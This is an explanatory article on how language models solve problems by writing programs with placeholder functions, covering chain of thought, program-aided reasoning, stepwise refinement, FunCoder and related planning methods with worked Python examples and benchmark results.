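# Solving problems by writing programs with placeholder functions: recursive decomposition in language models

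## Reasoning in words, reasoning in programs, and functions left unwritten

In recursive decomposition with placeholder functions, a large language model solves a problem by first writing a program for the whole problem. Where a part is hard, it writes only a call to a function that does not exist yet, with a name and a short description of what the function should do. It then writes the missing functions, some of which may call further missing functions, until the program can run. The method combines two older ideas. Programmers around 1970 worked out how to write a program's outline before its details, and in 2022 researchers found that language models solve more arithmetic problems when they write a program and leave the calculation to a computer.

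### Reasoning in words

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that a model built this way will answer a hard question as quickly as an easy one. Around 2022, models did poorly for this reason on GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,500 grade-school word problems. GPT-3, then the best-known large model, solved about 15% of them.

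Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a remedy that required no further training. They put eight worked examples in front of the question, each with a few sentences of reasoning between the problem and its answer, and the model copied the pattern. Google's PaLM model went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. Researchers call this step-by-step reasoning in words a chain of thought. For example, if Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, a chain of thought for working out how much she has left might be, "Five bagels at $3 each cost $15. Olivia had $23, and 23 − 15 = 8, so she has $8 left."

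The sentences help because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. By the time it reaches the subtraction, the 15 is already in the text. Wei and colleagues tested two variants to see whether something else explained the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, and in the other it gave its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than asking for the answer directly.

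The same dependence carries errors forward. If the model writes that five bagels cost $18, the next sentence will correctly subtract 18 from 23 and leave Olivia with $5. Longer chains have more steps that can go wrong. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, work out a case with 50 additions in a row, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about half of one percent. Even at 99% per step it is only about 60%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never goes back to fix one, so it overstates the chance of failure for a model that rechecks its work. Sampling many chains and taking the most common answer also helps, typically raising accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points in the experiments that van Duijn and colleagues review.

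Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached a wrong answer on GSM8K. In 46%, the reasoning was almost correct except for a calculation error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence. The sample is small and comes from one model that is now old, but the split is useful because the two groups need different fixes.

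A related weakness is called the knowing-doing gap. A model may write out a correct algorithm for a puzzle but lose track of the values when it carries out the steps itself. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this to people who can explain long division but still get 12345 ÷ 42 wrong. People use a calculator for such problems, and a model can similarly use a program.

### Handing the calculation to an interpreter

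An interpreter is an ordinary program that reads code, for instance in the Python language, and carries out each instruction exactly. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (short for program-aided language models), had a model write its reasoning as Python and passed the code to an interpreter. Their worked examples contained questions and programs but no final answers, so the model stopped once it had written the program. For Olivia's bagels it would write something like this:

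```python
cash = 23
bagels = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
spent = bagels * price_per_bagel
answer = cash - spent
```

Neither 15 nor 8 appears in the code. In the verbal solution, the model had to produce both numbers itself, by predicting them as it does any other word. In the program, it only has to specify that Olivia starts with 23, that 5 and 3 are multiplied, and that the result is subtracted from the 23, and the interpreter does the arithmetic. If bagels cost $3,147.29 and Olivia had enough money to buy them, the program would be no harder to write, but the verbal solution would need a long multiplication.

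The model still has to interpret the question correctly. If the five bagels had cost $3 altogether and the model had multiplied anyway, the interpreter would have returned 8 without any error. An interpreter therefore removes the calculation errors that Wei and colleagues catalogued, but a step missing from the reasoning will also be missing from the program.

Gao and colleagues found that Codex, a model OpenAI had trained on public code, solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems by writing programs and 65.6% by reasoning in words. Chen, Ma and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time and called it Program of Thoughts. Over seven sets of mathematical and financial questions, Codex averaged 68.9% with programs and 56.7% with words. Program of Thoughts could also call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations, so the model only had to set up an equation such as a cubic. For one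 set of multiple-choice questions, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave the interpreter's output back to the model, which used it to choose an option. If a program found that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, for example, the model had to convert that into a time of day.

These results came from 2022 models. A year later, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K in words alone, so the benchmark now leaves little room for improvement. It would take separate experiments to tell how much of the gain came from writing code and how much from running it. Meanwhile, the practice has spread well beyond arithmetic. In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe systems that keep an interpreter open, run a piece of code, feed the output back to the model and let it write the next piece. They value code in this role because it can be executed and inspected, and because it holds state, so a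 variable set in one step keeps its value in the next.

### Functions, placeholders and tests

The bagel program is a flat list of five lines. A problem that needs two hundred lines is another matter, since a model writing them from top to bottom has to settle each detail as it comes up, often before the overall plan is clear. Programmers handle this with functions. A function is a named piece of code that takes some inputs and returns an output, and other code can use it by name without knowing how it works inside. Here is Olivia's problem again, in a form that would serve for any order:

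```python
def total_cost(order: list) -> float:
    """Return the price of an order, given as
    (quantity, unit price) pairs."""
    pass

def money_left(cash: float, order: list) -> float:
    """Return the cash that remains after paying for the order."""
    return cash - total_cost(order)

assert money_left(23, [(5, 3)]) == 8
```

Each line that begins with `def` is a signature, which gives the function's name, its inputs and, after the arrow, the type of its output. The text in triple quotes describes the function in plain language. The signature and description together make up the specification, and the code beneath them is the body. `money_left` has a body, but `total_cost` has only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing and that programmers put where code will go later. *The pass statement*, a page from the University of Tartu's introductory course, describes this use. A function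 like `total_cost` is called a placeholder, or stub. A reader can already see that `money_left` is correct, provided that `total_cost` does what its description says.

The last line is a test. `assert` stops the program with an error unless the statement after it is true. At present the test cannot finish, because an empty function in Python returns a special value that means "nothing", and trying to subtract that value from 23 causes an error. Replacing `pass` with `return sum(n * price for n, price in order)` makes the test succeed. If the code leaves out the quantity by mistake, the order costs $3 and the test fails, because 20 is not 8.

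A body consisting only of `return 15` would also succeed, though it is useless for any other order. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) illustrated the limits of testing with a hardware circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying every possible pair, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that none remain.

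Tests are still the usual way to score a model that writes code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model gets a function's signature and description and has to write a body that passes the tests. Because a model's output varies between attempts, results are given as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1 and 70.2% at pass@100.

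To estimate pass@k for a problem, one generates *n* attempts, counts the *c* that pass, and computes the chance that a random group of *k* includes at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one of five attempts is right, four of the ten possible pairs include it, so the estimate for pass@2 is 0.4. The score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

A high pass@100 should be read with care, because it assumes that someone has the tests needed to pick out a correct program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared selection with and without tests, using a version of Codex with extra training on stand-alone functions. The model solved 77.5% of the problems when tests were used to choose among 100 attempts, but 44.5% when the choice was the attempt to which it had given the highest average probability per token. For many problems, then, the attempts included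 a correct program that selection by the model's own probabilities missed.

### Stepwise refinement

Writing `money_left` before `total_cost` follows a practice that programmers developed for their own use. Dijkstra demonstrated it on the task of printing the first thousand prime numbers. His first version of the program is a single instruction, "print first thousand prime numbers". Assuming the computer has no such instruction, he replaces it with two others, one to fill a table with the primes and one to print the table. Neither exists yet, so he refines each in turn. Filling the table means repeatedly finding the next prime, which requires a way to tell whether a number is prime. The process ends when every instruction belongs to what he called the "well-understood repertoire" of the machine.

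Dijkstra is candid about the difficulties. Nobody can work separately on filling the table and printing it until someone has decided what form the table takes, because both jobs use it. Halfway down, he noticed that every prime after 2 is odd, which would save a good deal of work, but he had to rewrite a higher level of the program to take advantage of it. A person or model that fixes a specification early runs the same risk of finding out later that it was the wrong one.

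Niklaus Wirth's *Program development by stepwise refinement* (1971) treated programming as a series of decisions about how to divide tasks into subtasks and how to structure the data they share. Dijkstra's notes reached a wider audience in *Structured Programming* (Dahl, Dijkstra and Hoare, 1972). By the end of the decade the approach was standard teaching. Floyd (2005), a reprint of a 1978 lecture titled *The Paradigms of Programming*, called structured programming the dominant paradigm in treatments of programming at the time, and described its first phase as splitting a problem into a very small number of simpler ones.

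Splitting a program into parts does not by itself make it more reliable. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of *N* parts is correct with probability *p*, the whole is correct with probability of about *p* to the power *N*, the same calculation as for the 50 additions. Ten functions at 90% each give a working program about one time in three. The advantage of a function over a sentence in a chain of thought is that it has a specification and a boundary, so someone can run it alone, find that it is broken and replace it without changing the rest. A language model can do the programmer's work by writing the outline, then a body for each placeholder, then bodies for any placeholders those bodies introduce.

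### Four ingredients

Systems that work this way combine a code format, decomposition, execution and checking, and published results often report their combined effect. In a code format, the model writes its steps in a programming language instead of prose. Decomposition splits a problem into parts that the model solves separately. In execution, an interpreter runs the code, so the model does not have to work out the result. Checking means using a test, an error message or a second version of the same function to help decide whether to accept what the model wrote.

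Decomposing a problem, writing code, running it and checking the answer do not have to occur together. A plan in plain English decomposes a problem without code. A model can write Python and then predict the output token by token instead of running the program. In their main comparison, Gao and colleagues ran each program once and accepted whatever number it returned, without checking it. HumanEval tests a function thoroughly but does not require decomposing it. When a system that combines all four outperforms a plain chain of thought, the score alone is not enough to determine which of them caused the improvement.

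## How a model turns a placeholder into a working program

Stepwise refinement becomes automatic once ordinary software can find the functions in a model's output that still lack a body and ask the model for each of them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus*, built a system of this kind called FunCoder. It works with existing language models and needs no further training. In outline, the software around the model does the following:

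```
solve(function):
    draft, helpers = model writes function, may add placeholders
    children = []
    for each helper in helpers:
        if helper has no body:
            helper = solve(helper)
        add helper to children
    if children is empty:
        return draft
    versions = draft + model's rewrites of function, given children
    return the version that agrees best with the others
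```

A function is the parent of the functions it calls, and they are its children. A function without children is a leaf. The procedure is recursive because `solve` calls itself, so it handles each placeholder the same way as the original problem. The final choice among versions matters only when the system requests several rewrites of one function. The system then runs them on the same inputs and keeps the one whose outputs most often match those of the others, which Chen, Tang and colleagues call functional consensus.

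### Splitting the problem

Take the problem of adding up the common factors of two numbers. The common factors of 12 and 18 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the answer for that pair is 12. FunCoder starts from a placeholder for the whole problem:

```python
def sum_common_factors(a: int, b: int) -> int:
    """Add up every factor that a and b share."""
    raise NotImplementedError()
```

The last line is a placeholder, like `pass` in `total_cost`, but it stops the program with an error if anything calls the function.

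The model's input begins with general instructions. Chen, Tang and colleagues tell the model that it may split a function that is too hard, and that it may leave the new functions unwritten as long as it describes them. It must not change the name, arguments or description of any function it receives. Two worked examples follow, one in which the answer introduces placeholders and one in which the function is easy enough to write outright. The code so far comes last, and at this point it is only the placeholder above. Suppose the model replies:

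```python
def sum_common_factors(a: int, b: int) -> int:
    """Add up every factor that a and b share."""
    return sum_common(find_factors(a), find_factors(b))

def find_factors(x: int) -> list:
    """Find the factors of x."""
    raise NotImplementedError()

def sum_common(xs: list, ys: list) -> int:
    """Add up the items that appear in both lists."""
    raise NotImplementedError()
```

FunCoder parses the reply, meaning that it works out the grammatical structure of the code, and finds one function with a body and two without. (If the reply had contained no valid code with the right signature, it would have asked again, up to three attempts in all.) The function tree now looks like this:

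```
sum_common_factors    draft
├── find_factors      placeholder
└── sum_common        placeholder
```

The system calls itself on `find_factors`. The instructions and worked examples stay the same, but the code so far is now the parent's draft and the placeholder that needs a body. Judging by the worked example in the prompt, the other placeholder is absent, so the model writes each child without its sibling in view. Factors come in pairs, since any *d* that divides 12 has a partner 12/*d*, and a search for pairs can stop at the square root. The model might use this:

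```python
def find_factors(x: int) -> list:
    """Find the factors of x."""
    pairs = []
    for d in range(1, int(x ** 0.5) + 1):
        if x % d == 0:
            pairs.append((d, x // d))
    return pairs
```

For 12, this function returns the pairs (1, 12), (2, 6) and (3, 4). The reply contains no new placeholders, so the function is a leaf and the system treats it as finished. It moves on to `sum_common`, with the parent's draft and that placeholder as the code so far, and gets another leaf:

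```python
def sum_common(xs: list, ys: list) -> int:
    """Add up the items that appear in both lists."""
    return sum(x for x in xs if x in ys)
```

```
sum_common_factors    draft
├── find_factors      finished
└── sum_common        finished
```

### Rewriting the parent

Every function now has a body, and a simpler system could stop here, but `sum_common_factors(12, 18)` returns 0. `find_factors` returns the pairs (1, 12), (2, 6) and (3, 4) for 12 and (1, 18), (2, 9) and (3, 6) for 18, so the two lists have no pair in common. Python reports no error. Each child function meets its specification, because the signature of `find_factors` specifies only that it returns a list, not what the list contains. The parent function was drafted to work with plain numbers.

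This is the kind of failure that the second pass of FunCoder is meant to repair. When the model drafts a parent, the children do not exist yet, so the draft may use them badly or misuse them. Once the children are finished, the system returns to the parent with a different set of instructions, which encourage the model to reuse existing functions, and one worked example. The code so far consists of the finished children and the parent's placeholder, without the body from the draft. With the body of `find_factors` in its input, the model can write a parent that unpacks the pairs:

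```python
def sum_common_factors(a: int, b: int) -> int:
    """Add up every factor that a and b share."""
    factors_a = {n for pair in find_factors(a) for n in pair}
    factors_b = {n for pair in find_factors(b) for n in pair}
    return sum_common(factors_a, factors_b)
```

The curly braces build a set, which keeps only one copy of each number, so a square such as 36, which has the factor pair (6, 6), gets a single 6. The sets for 12 and 18 are {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12} and {1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 18}. `sum_common` adds the common factors 1, 2, 3 and 6 and returns 12. All three functions in the tree are now finished.

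The rewrite changes only the parent's body. A child keeps the name, arguments and description that the model gave it as a placeholder. If the split was a mistake, the model can only ignore the child and do the work in the parent. Dijkstra had to settle the form of his table first, whereas FunCoder settles the form when it writes the child and then adapts the parent. This works only if the child's arguments were right.

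In a deeper tree, the system finishes one branch before it starts the next. Chen, Tang and colleagues trace a program in which A calls B and C, and B calls D and E. The model drafts A, drafts B, writes D, writes E, rewrites B, writes C and finally rewrites A. The five functions take seven model calls, one for each leaf and two for each of the others.

They also limit the number of tokens the model processes. Let *N* be the length of the finished program in tokens, and *k* the number of versions of each function in the rewriting pass. During drafting, each function appears at most once in the model's input and twice in its output (as a placeholder, then with a body), for at most 3*N* tokens. During rewriting, each function appears at most twice in the input and *k* times in the output, for at most (*k* + 2)*N* tokens. The total is at most (*k* + 5)*N*, or 6*N* for a single version, regardless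 of the tree's depth. This limit excludes the instructions and worked examples sent with every call, which can take more tokens than the program itself if the program is short.

### Deciding when to stop

FunCoder stops splitting when the model writes a function without introducing placeholders. The only other limit is a maximum tree depth of six levels. Whether to split a function therefore depends on the model's estimate of what it can write in one go, which a weak model can get wrong.

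*PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), short for planning after trial, replaces the estimate with an actual attempt. The model first writes five complete solutions, which are run on tests it has also written. If one passes every test, PaT accepts it. If all five fail, a second prompt tells the model that a direct attempt failed and that it must split the problem. Each sub-problem goes through the same procedure. If the assembled program still fails, the model splits the original problem again, this time with the working sub-solutions in its input, so it can replace a bad split. On contest problems, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, split hard problems much more often under this rule than under FunCoder's. The tests are a weak point, because a wrong test can reject a correct program and trigger a needless split. When Qwen3-4B wrote the tests, they were error-free for only 63.4% of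 HumanEval problems.

A model can also split a problem too much. *MoT* (Pan and Zhang, 2025) has the model write a plan of at most three levels. The model should stop expanding a step that it could write as a simple function without complicated branching, loops or boundary cases. It may also write a simple step in place instead of as a separate function. Even so, the paper's example program, which finds the largest sum among several lists and divides it by *K*, has one function that only calls Python's built-in `sum` and another that only does the division. These functions add calls and names without making the program simpler.

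### Planning everything first

The main alternative to splitting while writing is to fix a full plan before writing any code. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, showed a model eight problems with hand-written plans and had it plan the next one in the same style. A plan is a numbered list of short steps, each easy to implement and none of them going into detail. For the common factors, it might read:

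1. Find the factors of a.
2. Find the factors of b.
3. Collect the numbers that appear in both.
4. Return their sum.

The model then writes the whole program with the plan in its input. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to find the *n*-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. Codex missed the requirement that the number be prime when asked for the code directly, but with a four-step plan it wrote a separate function to test for primes and called it. Across benchmarks, planning raised pass@1 by up to 25.4% relative to direct generation and by up to 11.9% relative to a chain of thought.

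When the model writes the program in one pass, the code that finds the factors is already in its input by the time it reaches the summing code, so it is less likely to confuse pairs with numbers than in FunCoder's drafts. However, Jiang, Dong and colleagues take the single most probable plan and never revisit it, so a mistake in step 1 carries over into the code.

*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much a mistake in a plan matters. The researchers took the comments from the top of a strong model's solution and put them at the start of a weaker model's answer, where they act much like a plan. When the strong model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker model's pass@1 by 17.2 percentage points on average. They then had a language model falsify either the name of the algorithm or a key step in each set of comments. On one set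 of problems, Qwen3-8B scored 53.6% without comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the falsified ones. Shuffling the lines of the correct comments preserved about two-thirds of the gain.

Pan, Sun and colleagues also tried ten prompts to get the weaker models to write equally useful comments for themselves. The best prompt recovered only about a quarter of the gain. Asking a model for a plan does not give it a solution it could not otherwise find, and a model that follows a plan closely will do so even when the plan is wrong.

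Chen, Tang and colleagues object to planning a whole program in advance because the model cannot then adjust the top-level design during implementation. FunCoder decides whether to split a function only when it reaches that function, after the parent's code is written. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that long reasoning before answering is not enough, because much of a problem's difficulty appears only during implementation. They trained a model to pause and reason in the middle of a line of code, and it did so mostly where it was least certain of the next token. Their method outperformed the upfront-reasoning methods they compared it with on four coding benchmarks. It uses no placeholders, so the results support deciding late but not the use of placeholder functions in particular.

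Many systems fall between these two designs. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) lists some that check or revise the plan before coding, some that simulate it, and some that alternate between planning and coding. Parsel, a 2023 forerunner of FunCoder, has the model outline all the functions first and then combines separately written versions of them. In *LACUNA* (2026), the model fills a placeholder only when the running program reaches it. In *DecompRL* (2026), Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues split a problem once and have the model write each function separately. They expect no gain from this on a single attempt, because the model can't adapt each function body to the others.

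*Self-Decomposing Diffusion for Code Generation* (Shao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to coordinate functions written at the same time. It uses diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The model first writes a contract, which lists every unit of the program with a length budget, the names it defines and the names it uses. It then fills in all the units together, and each unit's text can depend on the unfinished text of the rest. A contract for the common factors program would record that `sum_common_factors` uses `find_factors`, but not whether the factors come as numbers or pairs. The model has to decide that while filling in the two function bodies. With two base models of 7 billion parameters each, the method raised pass@1 by up to 31.1 points and ran 7.5 to 13.7 times faster than ordinary decoding with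 the same model.

### What splitting and rewriting added

Chen, Tang and colleagues tested each stage of FunCoder separately on HumanEval, using a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that newer models have surpassed.

| Setting | pass@1 | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68.3% | 887 |
| Splitting only | 72.6% | 1,234 |
| Splitting and rewriting | 78.7% | 3,343 |
| Splitting, rewriting and consensus among 11 versions | 85.4% | 5,402 |

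Of the 164 problems, splitting solved seven more than the direct answer, and rewriting solved another ten. Splitting used about 8,000 extra tokens for each additional problem solved, and rewriting used about 35,000. The seven-problem margin is small, and another run could easily change it.

The direct answer is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because the one worked example in its prompt already has three helper functions written out in full. The 4.3 points gained from splitting therefore measure the benefit of postponing the helpers' bodies and writing them in separate calls, not the benefit of having helpers at all. The gain from rewriting could come from the model having the finished children in its input, as intended, or from its getting a second try at the parent. The ablation cannot separate these explanations because it has no run in which the model rewrites its direct answer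 without having split the problem.

The complete system, with consensus among 11 versions, also outperformed direct answers when used with other models. GPT-4 went from 82.9% to 94.5% on HumanEval and from 73.5% to 79.5% on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. On HumanEval, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, went from 61.6% to 79.7%, and GPT-4o mini, which already solved 87.3% directly, gained 4.2 points.

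On xCodeEval, a set of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, GPT-3.5 solved 20.2% of problems when it wrote programs directly and 31.4% with FunCoder. The rate rose from 15.2% to 29.5% on medium problems and from 4.6% to 11.6% on hard ones, but neither method solved any expert problems. One medium-to-hard problem asks for the smallest *v* such that the numbers up to *v* can supply presents for two friends with different dislikes. The direct program and FunCoder's both searched for *v* by repeatedly halving the range. The direct program checked candidates incorrectly and failed the first sample test. FunCoder moved the check into a function called `is_valid`, and its program passed.

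### Harder mathematics

Chen, Tang and colleagues also applied FunCoder to 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions graded from level 1 to level 5. The model writes a function called `solution` and splits it into smaller functions where necessary. The interpreter's output is the answer. FunCoder compared five versions of each function, and the baselines took a vote among five samples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for chain of thought (CoT) and FunCoder.

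| Level (problems) | GPT-3.5 CoT | GPT-3.5 FunCoder | GPT-4 CoT | GPT-4 FunCoder | GPT-4o mini CoT | GPT-4o mini FunCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (39) | 76.9 | 84.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 94.9 |
| 2 (90) | 48.9 | 65.9 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| 3 (108) | 50.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 81.5 |
| 4 (116) | 33.6 | 43.1 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 71.6 | 62.9 |
| 5 (147) | 21.8 | 37.4 | 50.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 63.9 |
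| All (500) | 40.0 | 54.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 73.2 |

With GPT-4, FunCoder's advantage was largest at level 5 and absent at level 1. GPT-3.5 gained at every level. With GPT-4o mini, the newest of the three, plain chain of thought did better than FunCoder overall and at every level except the hardest, so the method's benefits may not carry over to newer models.

One of the level 5 problems is to find the sum of the two smallest positive integers *a* for which 27*a* leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 40. The standard solution uses the inverse of 27, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 27 and divided by 40. The inverse is 3, since 27 × 3 = 81. GPT-3.5's chain of thought took it to be 4 and arrived at 28. FunCoder's `solution` called a function `find_inverse`, which called `extended_euclid`, a standard algorithm for finding inverses. The program found 11 and 51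 and returned the correct sum, 62.

GPT-3.5 scored only 41.0% on these problems when it wrote and ran a single program, as in Program of Thoughts, which was barely better than its score with chain of thought. A baseline that fed runtime errors back to the model so that it could repair its program reached 48.6%. Repairing errors without splitting the problem therefore achieved more than half of FunCoder's 13-point lead over Program of Thoughts. FunCoder also used an average of 7,076 tokens per problem, compared with 953 for Program of Thoughts.

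### Reruns on newer models

Yoon and colleagues reran FunCoder in 2026 on Qwen3 models of four sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek coding model. The basic benchmarks in the table are HumanEval and MBPP, each in its original version and one with more tests. The contest problems come from xCodeEval. Each cell gives pass@1 and, in brackets, the cost as a multiple of a direct answer from the same model.

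| Method | Qwen3-4B, basic | Qwen3-4B, contest | Qwen3-32B, basic | Qwen3-32B, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.1% (1.0) | 18.4% (1.0) | 83.4% (1.0) | 30.8% (1.0) |
| Best of five direct answers | 77.0% (3.4) | 27.0% (4.1) | 85.6% (3.5) | 39.8% (3.3) |
| FunCoder | 81.2% (8.3) | 29.0% (13.0) | 87.7% (8.9) | 42.4% (7.9) |
| Splitting only after failure | 83.1% (4.9) | 34.2% (17.9) | 88.4% (5.1) | 43.0% (6.0) |

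FunCoder still scored four to six points higher than direct answers on the basic benchmarks with all six models, but it used eight to nine times as much compute. On the contest problems, generating five direct answers and choosing one gave most of the same improvement with much less compute. With Qwen3-8B, this simpler method scored slightly higher than FunCoder, at 35.2% against 35.0%.

Splitting a problem only after a direct attempt failed scored higher than FunCoder for both models in the table. On the basic benchmarks, it used about 60% as much computation as FunCoder on average, because about three-quarters of the problems never needed a split. On the contest problems, it used more computation than FunCoder for the smallest models, because those models' direct attempts failed so often.

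A larger model can also be cheaper. Yoon and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B with FunCoder often costs more than a direct answer from Qwen3-32B, and it also scored lower on the basic benchmarks, at 81.2% against 83.4%. They got better value by having Qwen3-32B split the problem and Qwen3-8B write the functions. This system scored 87.4%, within a point of using the large model for everything, at 31% of the cost.

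## How a placeholder function differs from a step in a verbal plan

The four-step verbal plan for the common-factors problem and FunCoder's three functions divide the work in nearly the same way. Each has a part that finds the factors of a number and a part that picks out the common factors and adds them. They differ in what the model and the software around it can do with a part once it has a name.

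### Interfaces

The first step of the plan is "Find the factors of a." A model carrying it out for 12 might write 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, but it might also write the prime factors 2, 2 and 3, or leave out 12. The next step has to use whatever the model wrote. The signature `find_factors(x: int) -> list` is more specific. It specifies that the function takes one whole number and returns a list. If the parent passes two numbers by mistake, Python stops with an error, whereas a verbal plan has no comparable check when one step misuses another.

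The precision of an interface depends on how the model writes it. The word `list` allowed pairs where the parent's draft needed numbers, and the description "Find the factors of x" leaves unclear whether the factors should be prime, just as the plan does. Writing `list[int]` would have excluded pairs from the specification, although Python does not enforce such annotations when it runs a program. A specification is therefore a verbal step plus a small part that a machine can check.

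### Context

A model that reasons in words adds every step to one transcript. By the time it sums the common factors of 12 and 18, its input contains both lists of factors, along with any numbers it tried and rejected. FunCoder's model writes `sum_common` from a shorter input that contains neither list, so fewer stray numbers can mislead it. But this separation also allowed the mix-up between pairs and numbers.

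Code does not guarantee the separation, since a model that writes a whole program in one pass also works in a single transcript.

### Loops, reuse and repair

Finding a number's factors by trial means testing every whole number up to its square root. That takes 3 tests for 12, 18 for 360 and 1,000 for a million. A model working in words has to write out these divisions or rely on memory, and each division is another chance for error. The code for `find_factors` contains one loop and is the same length for any number. A verbal plan can also describe the loop in one sentence, but the model still has to work through every round to get an answer.

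The parent calls `find_factors` twice, once for each number, and a third number would take one more call. With a verbal plan, the model works out the factors separately for each number and may do it differently the second time.

A mistake in a reused function also affects every call to it. Suppose the model leaves out the `+ 1` in the loop of `find_factors`, so the search stops one candidate too early. The function then misses the pair (3, 4) for 12, and the program returns 9 instead of 12. Running `find_factors(12)` alone gives `[(1, 12), (2, 6)]`, which shows where the fault is. Restoring the `+ 1` corrects every call without changing the other two functions.

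A model that forgets 3 and 4 while listing the factors of 12 in words will also arrive at 9. It then has to redo everything it wrote after the faulty list, because all of it depends on that list. Nobody can check a step written in words by running it. One can ask the model to repeat the step, but its answer may change between attempts, and someone has to judge which is right.

### Recursive decomposition in words

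Chain of thought neither uses code nor solves parts separately, so a fairer comparison for FunCoder is a method that solves parts separately but describes them in ordinary language. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-3 break a question into easier ones and then answer them in order, with the earlier questions and answers included in each new prompt. In one test the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". It solved "think, machine" first and reused the answer, "ke". The worked examples in the prompt used lists of at most three words. On 12-word lists, least-to-most prompting scored 74.0% and chain of thought 31.8%, or 38.4% when its prompt had eight worked examples.

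The gap was wider on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On a test set of long sequences, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%. With both methods, the model wrote repeated actions as Python expressions that a script expanded afterwards, so the notation does not explain the difference.

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, went further and gave each kind of sub-problem a prompt of its own, called a handler, with its own worked examples. One prompt chooses the next question and the handler for it, and ordinary software passes the question on and records the answer. For the common factors of 12 and 18, a run might go like this:

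| Handler | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| factors | What are the factors of 12? | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 |
| factors | What are the factors of 18? | 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 18 |
| common | Which numbers are in both lists? | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| add | What is the sum of these numbers? | 12 |

Like a function, a handler has a name, the system can reuse it, and a developer can test it alone and replace it. It can also be an ordinary program, such as a search engine, or call itself. For example, to reverse a long list, a handler cuts the list in half, calls itself on each half until the pieces are down to three items, and joins the results in the opposite order.

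Khot and colleagues tested whether separate prompts improved results or whether the more detailed instructions explained the gain. They wrote a chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same steps for a task of picking a certain letter from each word and joining the letters. The separate prompts did better. Both methods used the same reasoning in the same language, so the gain came from giving each step its own prompt and examples.

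In *Recursion of Thought*, Lee and Kim (2023) trained models to open new contexts themselves. When the model reaches a sub-question, it writes a special token. The software starts a fresh context containing only that sub-question, and the answer replaces the token in the original context. In a long addition, each sub-question is a smaller sum. After training, GPT-3 was nearly perfect at 48-digit addition and 16-digit multiplication, although the working could run to tens of thousands of tokens and the model could take in only 2,048 at a time. A Transformer (the standard type of language model) with just 536,000 parameters learned 32-digit multiplication.

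A small model trained to write out all its working in one transcript was also nearly perfect when the working fitted in its context window, so in these tests recursion helped more with solving larger problems than with accuracy. The recursive method also depended on training with correct working for every task. Lee and Kim could not get satisfactory accuracy from prompting alone, because solving a problem with thousands of sub-problems requires getting each one right more than 99.9% of the time.

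The closest verbal counterpart to a placeholder function comes from Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. In this method, the model either declares a problem simple enough to solve directly or splits it into labelled sub-problems, which go through the same procedure. A separate prompt merges the answers. One sub-problem can use the label of another in place of an answer that does not exist yet:

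- P-1: List the factors of 12.
- P-2: List the factors of 18.
- P-3: Add up the numbers that appear in both {P-1} and {P-2}.

A scheduler solves P-1 and P-2 and inserts their answers into P-3 before the model sees it. Unlike `find_factors`, which stands for a procedure that works on any number, a label such as P-1 stands for a single answer. For a new pair such as 20 and 30, the verbal method has to call the model again for every part, but the finished program needs no calls.

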